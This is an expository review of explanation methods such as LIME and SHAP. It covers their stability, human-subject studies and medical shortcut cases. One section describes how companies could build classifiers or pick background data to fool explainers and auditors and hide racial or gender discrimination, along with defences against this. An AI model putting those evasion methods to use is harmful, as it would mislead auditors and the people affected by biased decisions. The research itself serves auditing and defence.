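Sengupta and colleagues tested such a constant explanation, and it scored a perfect 1 for stability over time. But a linear model trained on its top features had no predictive power, with an R² of about zero. A gradient-based explanation scored 0.21 for stability, and its top features gave an R² of 0.87. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) also found that less stable explanations can be more accurate, using two kinds of simple model whose workings the researchers knew. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three methods tested, but its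 explanations were the most accurate.

An accurate explanation sometimes has to change sharply between similar applicants. Suppose the bank's model cuts an applicant's estimate by 20 points once her debts exceed 10,000. Two otherwise identical applicants with debts of 9,990 and 10,010 then get estimates 20 points apart. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the estimate and the average estimate, so the two applicants' totals also differ by 20 points. The local Lipschitz estimate would be huge, but an explanation that changed less would misdescribe the model.

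Explanations may need to differ even when the predictions are the same. If the estimate rises with income up to 40,000 and falls beyond it, applicants earning 39,900 and 40,100 may get equal estimates. A slightly higher income would raise the first applicant's estimate and lower the second's, so an explanation of the model's local behaviour should give income opposite signs for the two.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for a fault may want to see everything that affected the output, including background noise in an image. Someone trying to learn about the world from the model needs an explanation limited to features that the model uses consistently for similar inputs. The refused applicant needs to know about any sharp cut-off near her figures, because paying off a small debt might change the bank's decision.

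## Experiments in which explanations were made to mislead

LIME and SHAP rely on a model's outputs for artificial inputs, including impossible ones such as the 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A dishonest company could exploit this by building a model that treats artificial inputs differently from real applications. The explanation would then describe behaviour that real applicants never encounter. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this danger to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars' software cut pollution during official tests but not on the road.

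### Models that decided by race or gender alone

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including Sameer Singh from the LIME team, tested how far such a deception could go. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let customers or a regulator query it. Their models decided real cases by a single sensitive feature, race or gender, but used a harmless feature on inputs that looked artificial, to hide the discrimination.

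The researchers used three data sets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and includes a commercial tool's scores for their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. In the first two, the cover feature was a random value unrelated to race. In German Credit, it was the loan rate as a percentage of income. The results below are for the tenth of each data set that they held back for testing.

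| Data set | Real basis of decisions | LIME put the cover feature first | SHAP did not put the real basis first | Agreement with the openly biased model (models built against SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The deception worked almost completely against LIME. The models built to fool LIME gave the same answer as the openly biased model in every held-out case, so the imagined company lost nothing by using them. For one defendant, race had a LIME score of −0.42 before the deception and 0 after it, while the score of the cover feature rose from 0 to 0.42.

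SHAP was harder to fool, as the last column shows. On Communities and Crime, the model's answer differed from the one the company wanted for a quarter of the real communities. A random yes-or-no feature would match the biased model about half the time by chance, so 75% agreement suggests that the model used the cover feature to decide about half of the real communities. SHAP correctly ranked that feature above race for those communities, so the 100% figure overstates SHAP's failure.

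The company may lose less than these figures suggest. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) repeated the experiment with one cover feature and found agreement of 97% on Communities and Crime, 93% on COMPAS and 83% on German Credit.

When Slack and colleagues used two cover features instead of one, LIME still ranked both above race in nearly every case. The deception worked less often on SHAP, removing race from first place in 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. The researchers attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one stands out.

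Models built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, and models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A company would therefore have to guess which method the auditor will use, and an auditor who runs both is more likely to notice something odd. Changing LIME's kernel width or the number of background points in SHAP did not protect against the deception. The experiment was run with LIME's usual binning of numbers switched off, so it does not directly measure how easily a company could deceive the default version for tables.

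An auditor can't treat a low score for race as evidence that a model ignores race. A high score is still a good reason to investigate, because a company has nothing to gain from making its model look more discriminatory than it is.

### Selective background data and retrained models

A company can also mislead an auditor without changing its model. SHAP scores can change sign when the background data changes, as the applicant's income score did. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the company chooses that data to influence the scores.

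In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model favours one group. The company attributes the gap to acceptable features, such as physical strength in a job that involves heavy lifting. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, but for privacy reasons the company supplies only a sample of its records. Across 46 trials, selective sampling reduced the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on Communities and Crime and on US census data. In one census example, gender dropped from the largest negative score to sixth place.

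The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection. They could compare only the model's outputs for the sample with its outputs for everyone, because the auditor never saw the features of people outside the sample. Letting the auditor draw the sample from the full records would remove the opportunity to select a misleading one. The deception hid the reason for the gap between the groups, but the gap itself remained unchanged and visible.

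In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues instead retrained neural networks so that a chosen sensitive feature would appear unimportant. The retraining misled six explanation methods at once, including LIME and SHAP. On the census data, SHAP placed gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people before the retraining and for almost nobody afterwards. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to about 30. Accuracy on new cases dropped by only two or three percentage points on three of the four data sets, and by four to six on German Credit.

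The retrained networks were generally more accurate than networks given a constant value for the sensitive feature, so they had probably not just stopped using that feature. After retraining, some treated the groups less equally and others more equally, with no consistent pattern. The low scores therefore could not be used to tell whether a network was fair.

Even a correct score of zero for gender does not show that a model's outcomes are equal for men and women. Dimanov and colleagues describe a small model that ignores gender, yet approves both deserving men and rejects the only deserving woman because of her other feature.

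### Making the questions look real

Slack and colleagues' deception works only if the model can tell artificial inputs from real ones. When they made their COMPAS models worse at this, both LIME and SHAP identified race again. An obvious defence is therefore to make the artificial inputs more realistic, as *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) proposed for LIME soon after the problem became known.

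Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested three programs that learn the patterns in the training data and generate new cases to match. They made the test harder by giving the deceptive models the same programs. Two of the three made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that data set are shares that must add up to a whole, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups, and the researchers suspect that the generated cases broke this rule. The third program made LIME easier to deceive.

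SHAP improved most with a generator based on decision trees, though less than LIME did. The older sampling method from Ljubljana was already quite robust without one. Realistic sampling barely changed SHAP's explanations of models not built to deceive, but it changed LIME's considerably, so an auditor who adopts it for LIME is in effect using a different method. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists related defences, such as drawing SHAP's replacement values only from cases similar to the one being explained.

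Carmichael and Scheirer tried to detect this deception. Their method first records the model's answers to real cases. For each artificial input, it then checks whether the model's answer is consistent with its answers to the most similar real cases. Frequent mismatches suggest that the model may be treating artificial inputs differently from real ones. The method can also discard the suspicious inputs and calculate the explanation from the rest.

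This method flagged every deceptive model and no honest ones, but for LIME the margin was tiny. One honest model had a suspicion score of 0.11, and the lowest score of a deceptive model was 0.12. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing all the scores, whereas an auditor would have to choose it in advance. For SHAP the margin was much wider, with honest models scoring 0 or below and deceptive ones 0.12 or above.

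Discarding suspicious inputs also repaired the explanations. One score measured how highly LIME ranked the features that the model really used. On COMPAS, a deception with two cover features lowered this score from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it. But the auditor needs realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, and many queries, which may alert the company. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a company that cheats only occasionally, and they cite other work suggesting that rare manipulation is hard to detect.

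Another option is to avoid artificial inputs. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit a simple model to the answers the original model has already given in real cases, and score each feature by how much it helps to predict those answers. They repeated the setup of Slack and colleagues in ten experiments. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in 100% of cases in six of them.

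That result is impressive but unsurprising, since a model that treats artificial inputs differently can't mislead a method that uses none. Rule of Thumb also differs in that it measures how much a feature helps to predict a model's outputs. A feature can do that without the model using it, as with the feature and its copy, so a high score for race would not prove that the model uses race directly.

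### Comparing outcomes by group

Simply counting the outcomes for each group would have exposed the bias in the models of Slack and colleagues, without any explanation method. A model that decides by race alone gives the favourable outcome to everyone in one group and to nobody in the other.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, recommend testing a model's decisions directly. An examiner must be able to query a company's model to check that the company's explanations have anything to do with it. Once she can do that, they argue, she no longer needs the explanations, because she can choose her own cases and look for discrimination in the model's decisions.

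Counting outcomes reveals a gap between men and women, but not whether the model used gender or some acceptable feature that differs between them. Some auditors ask about this, and it was the point in dispute in the scenario of Laberge and colleagues. The result also depends on which cases are counted. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a company that selects the data for a published fairness test can make an unfair system look fair, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect.

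A company that knows which cases are part of an audit can cheat even when the auditor selects them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers would hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups. The auditor might include a few check cases for which she already knows the model's usual answer, perhaps from the company's public service. With five check cases, and an 80% chance that the company fails to recognise each one, she has only about a 2% chance of catching the two changes, according to their formula.

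Their solution is to hide the audited cases in a larger set. The company must answer 2,000 cases, for example, and an encryption technique lets the auditor retrieve 400 of the answers without revealing which ones. By their formulas, changing about 220 answers would give the company a 95% chance of passing, and the same five check cases would then expose it about 37% of the time. The proof shows only that 220 changes are enough, so fewer might also be enough. In simulations on three data sets, hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped little when one group made up only 8% of the cases, because changing a few answers greatly shifts a small group's average.

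### When the audited company supplies the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may contest it has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the background data and the model.

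These choices give it a lot of control over the explanations, even without trickery. On a diabetes data set, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient for whom both made the same prediction. On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same type of model trained on random labels, so someone who saw only the explanations would struggle to tell whether the model had learned anything.

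Laboratory experiments show that companies could build deceptive models, but not how many would. Owning such a model would be risky because its code could reveal the intention to deceive, and Bordt and colleagues accept that a code review could in principle find explicit manipulation. Choosing the most convenient of several defensible explanations is probably the greater threat, because it takes less work and is much easier to deny. Even an examiner with the source code and training data could not prove that choice wrong, since there is no single correct explanation to compare it with.

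Companies sometimes adapt to what an auditor can see. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation which reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. That case did not involve LIME or SHAP, but the incentive was similar.

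The refused applicant is in a weaker position than a regulator because she receives only one explanation of one decision. Bordt and colleagues suggest that many applicants might pool their decisions and explanations. The applicants could then at least check whether the bank's reasons were consistent from one person to the next.

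## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Even an accurate explanation doesn't help people who misunderstand it. Researchers have tested explanations on students, paid online workers, data scientists and doctors, but they have not all measured the same thing.

Suppose a bank shows a loan officer SHAP scores for every application. She may like them. She may trust the model more, which is good only if the model is reliable. She may learn to predict the model's output for the next applicant. Or she may make better lending decisions, which is usually the reason for showing her the scores. Any of these can happen without the others, so a study that measures one is weak evidence about the rest.

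### Message headers and snow

The LIME paper includes three experiments with people. Two used the classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" partly by their headers. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version of it after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
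| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy. In each version of the experiment, 100 online workers compared the two classifiers by their explanations of the same few messages, with at most six words in each explanation. The workers had to say which classifier would do better in the real world, and they were good at picking the cleaned one. They did best when LIME generated the explanations and SP-LIME selected the messages.

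In the second experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people worked in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new people continued from each classifier produced in the round before, which led to 250 final classifiers. Each took under 11 minutes of human work across the three rounds, and on average the final classifiers did much better on the web pages than the original classifier.

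Neither experiment had a group that worked without explanations. The paper does cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these messages and still missed the problem, which suggests that the explanations helped. But a cruder way of choosing words also worked well in the first experiment, so the benefit was not unique to LIME.

The third experiment used photographs. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing the patches LIME had highlighted. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the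 number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

That is a large change, but the flaw was planted and easy to see. Twelve students had suspected the background before they saw any explanation, and both mistakes were evidence for it. Everyone also knows that a snowy background is no reason to call a dog a wolf. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the extra suspicion may have come from hearing the same questions twice.

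### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

A developer checking a real model usually doesn't know whether it has a shortcut, or what the shortcut might be. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recreated this situation with dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

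One group saw only predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad attributions, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept someone has named in advance. These were the median ratings for the classifiers with a shortcut:

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
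|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, even without a warning. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifiers. TCAV can test whether a classifier relies on a hospital's tag on an X-ray, for example, but only if someone thinks of the tag first.

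The study did not include LIME or SHAP, so it is indirect evidence about them. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad and three related attribution methods on X-rays of hands. When a model relied on a tag and the X-ray contained one, the methods highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it. When the X-ray had no tag, they gave little sign that a model relied on one. A developer could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real fault, depending on which images she opened.

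*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It proposes a computed measure, which can show that explanations contain a clue to a shortcut but not that people would notice it.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used plots of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and needs no post hoc explanation.

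The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything odd about it. On average, the 11 identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The test agreed with SHAP because both reflected the same faulty data.

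The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not completely ignored the plots. But few expressed suspicion, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the others did.

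Most people could not explain what the plots showed. Across both tools, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in the plot for a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. SHAP users also correctly answered fewer factual questions about their plots than users of the additive model did.

Neither study had a group without explanation tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data. Twenty-five had SHAP plots, and another 25 got some hints but had to find or write their own code to examine the model.

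The group without ready-made plots answered 59.2% of the questions correctly and took 19.65 minutes on average. The SHAP group answered 42.4% correctly in 4.63 minutes. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People with interactive tools did no better than those with SHAP plots, although they reported more mental effort.

The test was somewhat biased against the plots. Each question included a wrong answer designed to look right to someone who glanced at the plots, and the comparison group saw fewer ready-made plots that could mislead them. The 17-point gap may therefore exaggerate the harm in ordinary work, but it is still good evidence that a clear plot can stop people from investigating further. Participants who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate.

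Experience may change how people use such tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*, and found that curiosity drove the novices while the experts cared more about efficiency and caution. In the 2024 experiment, however, experience made people only slightly less likely to choose the visually tempting wrong answers, and no less likely to settle for a merely plausible one.

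### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation teaches someone how a model works, they should be able to predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that estimated from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

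In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and tried the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw one input and its output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students could not succeed just by knowing the right answers.

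On the census data, students were right about 71% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. On film reviews it added 1 point, with a margin of about 10. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy on either kind of data, although one that compared inputs with similar known cases helped in the counterfactual test.

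The census result is the best direct evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's output, but it is not strong. The researchers tested five methods on two kinds of data. If no method had an effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this extreme about 13% of the time. They did not test SHAP.

One film review shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original had a starting value of 0.91, and all five of its word weights were below 0.04. A reader would not expect from those numbers that changing three words could reverse the prediction.

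The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews they gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.78 out of 7, although it barely improved their predictions there. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly after reading it.

Because experiments with people are slow, some researchers now replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language models can make their predictions without using the explanations. When they do, a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

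### Deciding with a model's help

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in most of them the model was much better at the task than the people. In one, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people helped by the model and its explanations 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to agree with a better model will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when the model is wrong.

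Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. (The lead author is Gagan Bansal, not Hase's co-author Mohit Bansal, and LIME's creator Marco Tulio Ribeiro was also on the team.) They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version. These are the results for beer reviews:

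| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Workers who saw the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| Workers who also saw words highlighted by LIME | 88% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no measurable improvement. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant, and the results of the other two tasks followed the same pattern. For the law questions, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

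On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the model's mistakes. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger of bad advice that comes with a persuasive explanation.

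Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one researcher picked out convincing phrases by hand and also showed a counterargument when the model was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw these explanations found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate.

### Experiments with clinicians

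Doctors can check an explanation against more knowledge than online workers can. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found a small benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using a model's predictions, with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they cleared, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's, so the result may not apply to a SHAP plot.

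An experiment with attributions found a smaller benefit. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad attributions. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from adding attributions was not statistically significant.

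Some studies cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the accuracy of eight kidney specialists rose by 10.0% when they used a system that showed both, compared with no help. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.619). Even a significant gain would not have shown whether the explanations contributed to it.

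The type of explanation and the reader's experience may both affect whether an explanation helps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the features in each image than with general prototypes. In another experiment, less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations but experts did not. DHInsights (2026), a health-technology publication, reports on an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and laypeople assessed skin lesions. The experiment found that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

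*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied how 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients facing surgery, before and after seeing a system's advice. They judged six cases in each format: the advice alone, the advice with a SHAP plot, or the advice with a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical interpretation than in either other format. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave average ratings of 2.97 out of 5 for the advice alone, 3.63 with the SHAP plot and 4.08 with the plot and clinical interpretation.

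This is good evidence that doctors prefer words to a bare plot. But the main outcome was acceptance, which counts a doctor who accepts wrong advice as a success. The third format also contained more information than the second, so the experiment does not show that clinical text could replace SHAP scores.

Better decisions are therefore the least supported of the four outcomes for LIME and SHAP. The LIME paper's newsgroups experiments suggest that explanations help people choose or repair a model. But none of these experiments found that people decided individual cases more accurately when they saw LIME or SHAP scores with the model's prediction than when they saw the prediction alone.

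### Liking and trust

Most clinicians who rate SHAP's explanations say they like them. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors each reviewed three heart patients' cases and gave SHAP's summary plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME 3.1. Some found LIME too technical. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model of heart rhythms. Neither result shows whether the doctors made more accurate diagnoses.

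People may like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many heart specialists and other staff praised SHAP plots for matching their clinical experience. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A model with a serious fault might still produce a plot that reassures people by matching their expectations.

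*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that adding explanations did not significantly change health workers' satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses who more often looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters were also more satisfied (r = 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not test whether the nurses understood the SHAP scores.

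Explanations can change how much people trust a model, but not always for the better. Students in the husky experiment rightly lost trust in a bad classifier, while workers in the beer-review experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came with explanations. Asking people whether they trust a model may not reveal this, because clinicians sometimes say they are sceptical of a model's advice and then rely on it anyway. A hospital that wants to know whether SHAP plots help its doctors would have to compare their decisions with and without the plots, including in cases where the model is wrong.

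Tests of whether explanations help people are still rare. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside scans and similar imaging. Two showed explanations to clinical users, and none tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

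## Medical cases in which attributions exposed shortcuts

Researchers planted the fault in the husky experiment. Researchers have also used Shapley-based scores to look for real faults in medical models, and have sometimes found them.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, from the laboratory that produced SHAP, doubted some of the impressive published results and reported their audit in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

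They were suspicious because developers, short of images of a new disease, often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the images or the way patients were positioned, then predicts the diagnosis. A model can score well by recognising the collection, and testing it on images from the same two collections won't reveal this.

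The published papers usually explained how to train a model but did not provide the trained model, and the same instructions can produce different models. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a typical network, varied it slightly many times, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. The models did well on held-out images from the original collections, but the Allen School wrote that their accuracy was "reduced by half" on images from other hospital systems. That phrase is probably imprecise, because a yes-or-no classifier whose accuracy fell from near-perfect to half that would be guessing.

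The researchers also trained models on images from a single region. These models did just as badly on images from elsewhere, although many people had expected this approach to be safer.

These results showed that the models had learned something that did not carry over to other hospitals, but did not identify what it was. Different equipment or sicker patients could also have contributed to the drop. The researchers then used attributions to find out what the models were using.

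### Expected gradients

Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 features, far too many for Kernel SHAP to handle one by one. The team used expected gradients, which relies on the slope of the neural network's output with respect to each pixel. A single backward calculation gives the slopes for all the pixels.

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced the method as an extension of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients needs one reference image, and an all-black image is a common choice. A black pixel in the real image then never changes on the way from the reference, so it scores zero even if the network relies on its being black. Expected gradients averages over many reference images drawn from the background data:

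EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [slope of f with respect to pixel i, at x′ + α(x − x′)]

Here x is the patient's X-ray, f is the network, x′ is a random background image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends the two images, so an α of 0.25 gives a quarter of the patient's X-ray and three quarters of the background image. It measures how steeply the network's output changes with each pixel at that blend, and multiplies that slope by the difference between the two images at that pixel. It repeats this with new random draws, 200 by default in the SHAP package, and averages the results to get each pixel's score. With enough draws, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this X-ray and its average output for the background images.

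The method is related to Shapley values through the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to games with infinitely many players. Shapley's rule adds whole features one after another, whereas the Aumann-Shapley version divides each feature into tiny portions and adds portions of all the features at the same rate.

Shapley's rule and the gradual path can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs x₁² × x₂, both inputs are 1, and both reference values are 0. Neither input has any effect alone, so Shapley's rule gives each of them 1/2. On the gradual path, x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3, because squaring makes the output more sensitive to x₁.

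The SHAP documentation therefore describes expected gradients as an approximation to SHAP values. *Attribution algorithms*, part of the documentation for Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, adds that the approximation assumes independent features and a linear response between the input and the reference. But neighbouring pixels are not independent, and deep networks rarely respond linearly. Blending two patients' chest images also creates an artificial image, which has the same problems as other artificial inputs.

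Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients in 18 tests on synthetic data, and expected gradients did better in 17, mostly by small margins. They had designed the method for use during training, when a developer can penalise a network for undesirable attributions. When they penalised abrupt differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, a network that classified small colour photographs became more robust to noise, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

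The impossibility theorem applies to expected gradients because the method is both complete and linear. A bright patch on its heat map therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the patch would change the diagnosis.

### Swapping the text

Some of the heat maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Janizek warned that a model might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many.

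The researchers drew specific hypotheses from these maps and tested them by changing the images. They first trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. Physics World reports that the models under audit typically misclassified the altered images. The networks had therefore changed features that the models used, but they could change many features at once, so this test could not isolate the effect of any one.

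In a more specific test, the researchers swapped the written text between paired X-rays, one positive and one negative. The models performed worse. Since the lungs stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the models relied on the text, but it doesn't show how much they relied on the corners or the diaphragm.

Removing the text would not have been enough to repair the models, because when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that can't use one difference between the sources can use another. Janizek said that the usual methods for reducing such associations fail when the association is perfect. The team recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images. They also found that changing the data mattered much more than changing the design of the network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest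 Radiographs* (2025) notes that similar shortcuts occur beyond COVID-19 and that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

The harm to patients was probably small, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research.

### Low oxygen during surgery

A few years earlier, Lundberg had found a model that relied on which hospital a patient was in. The model was part of Prescience, a system that warns anaesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen may fall too low. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained it on 53,126 procedures at two hospitals and described the work in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; final version 2018).

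Prescience estimates the risk of low oxygen before the operation, and then repeatedly estimates it for the next five minutes. It shows each factor as a multiplier of the odds. For one patient, a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. Together these raised the odds to about 2.4 times their usual level.

When the researchers averaged each feature's importance over many procedures, they found that the hospital strongly influenced the estimates made before surgery. One of the hospitals was a major trauma centre, and injured patients are more prone to low oxygen, so the hospital's name stood in for the patients' condition. It mattered little once the operation began, presumably because the monitors then measured that condition directly.

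The data correctly showed that patients at the trauma centre faced a higher risk, so the feature was useful at those two hospitals, but it could be useless or misleading at a third. The explanation fits both the feature's drop in importance during surgery and what the researchers knew about the hospitals, but neither is a test of it.

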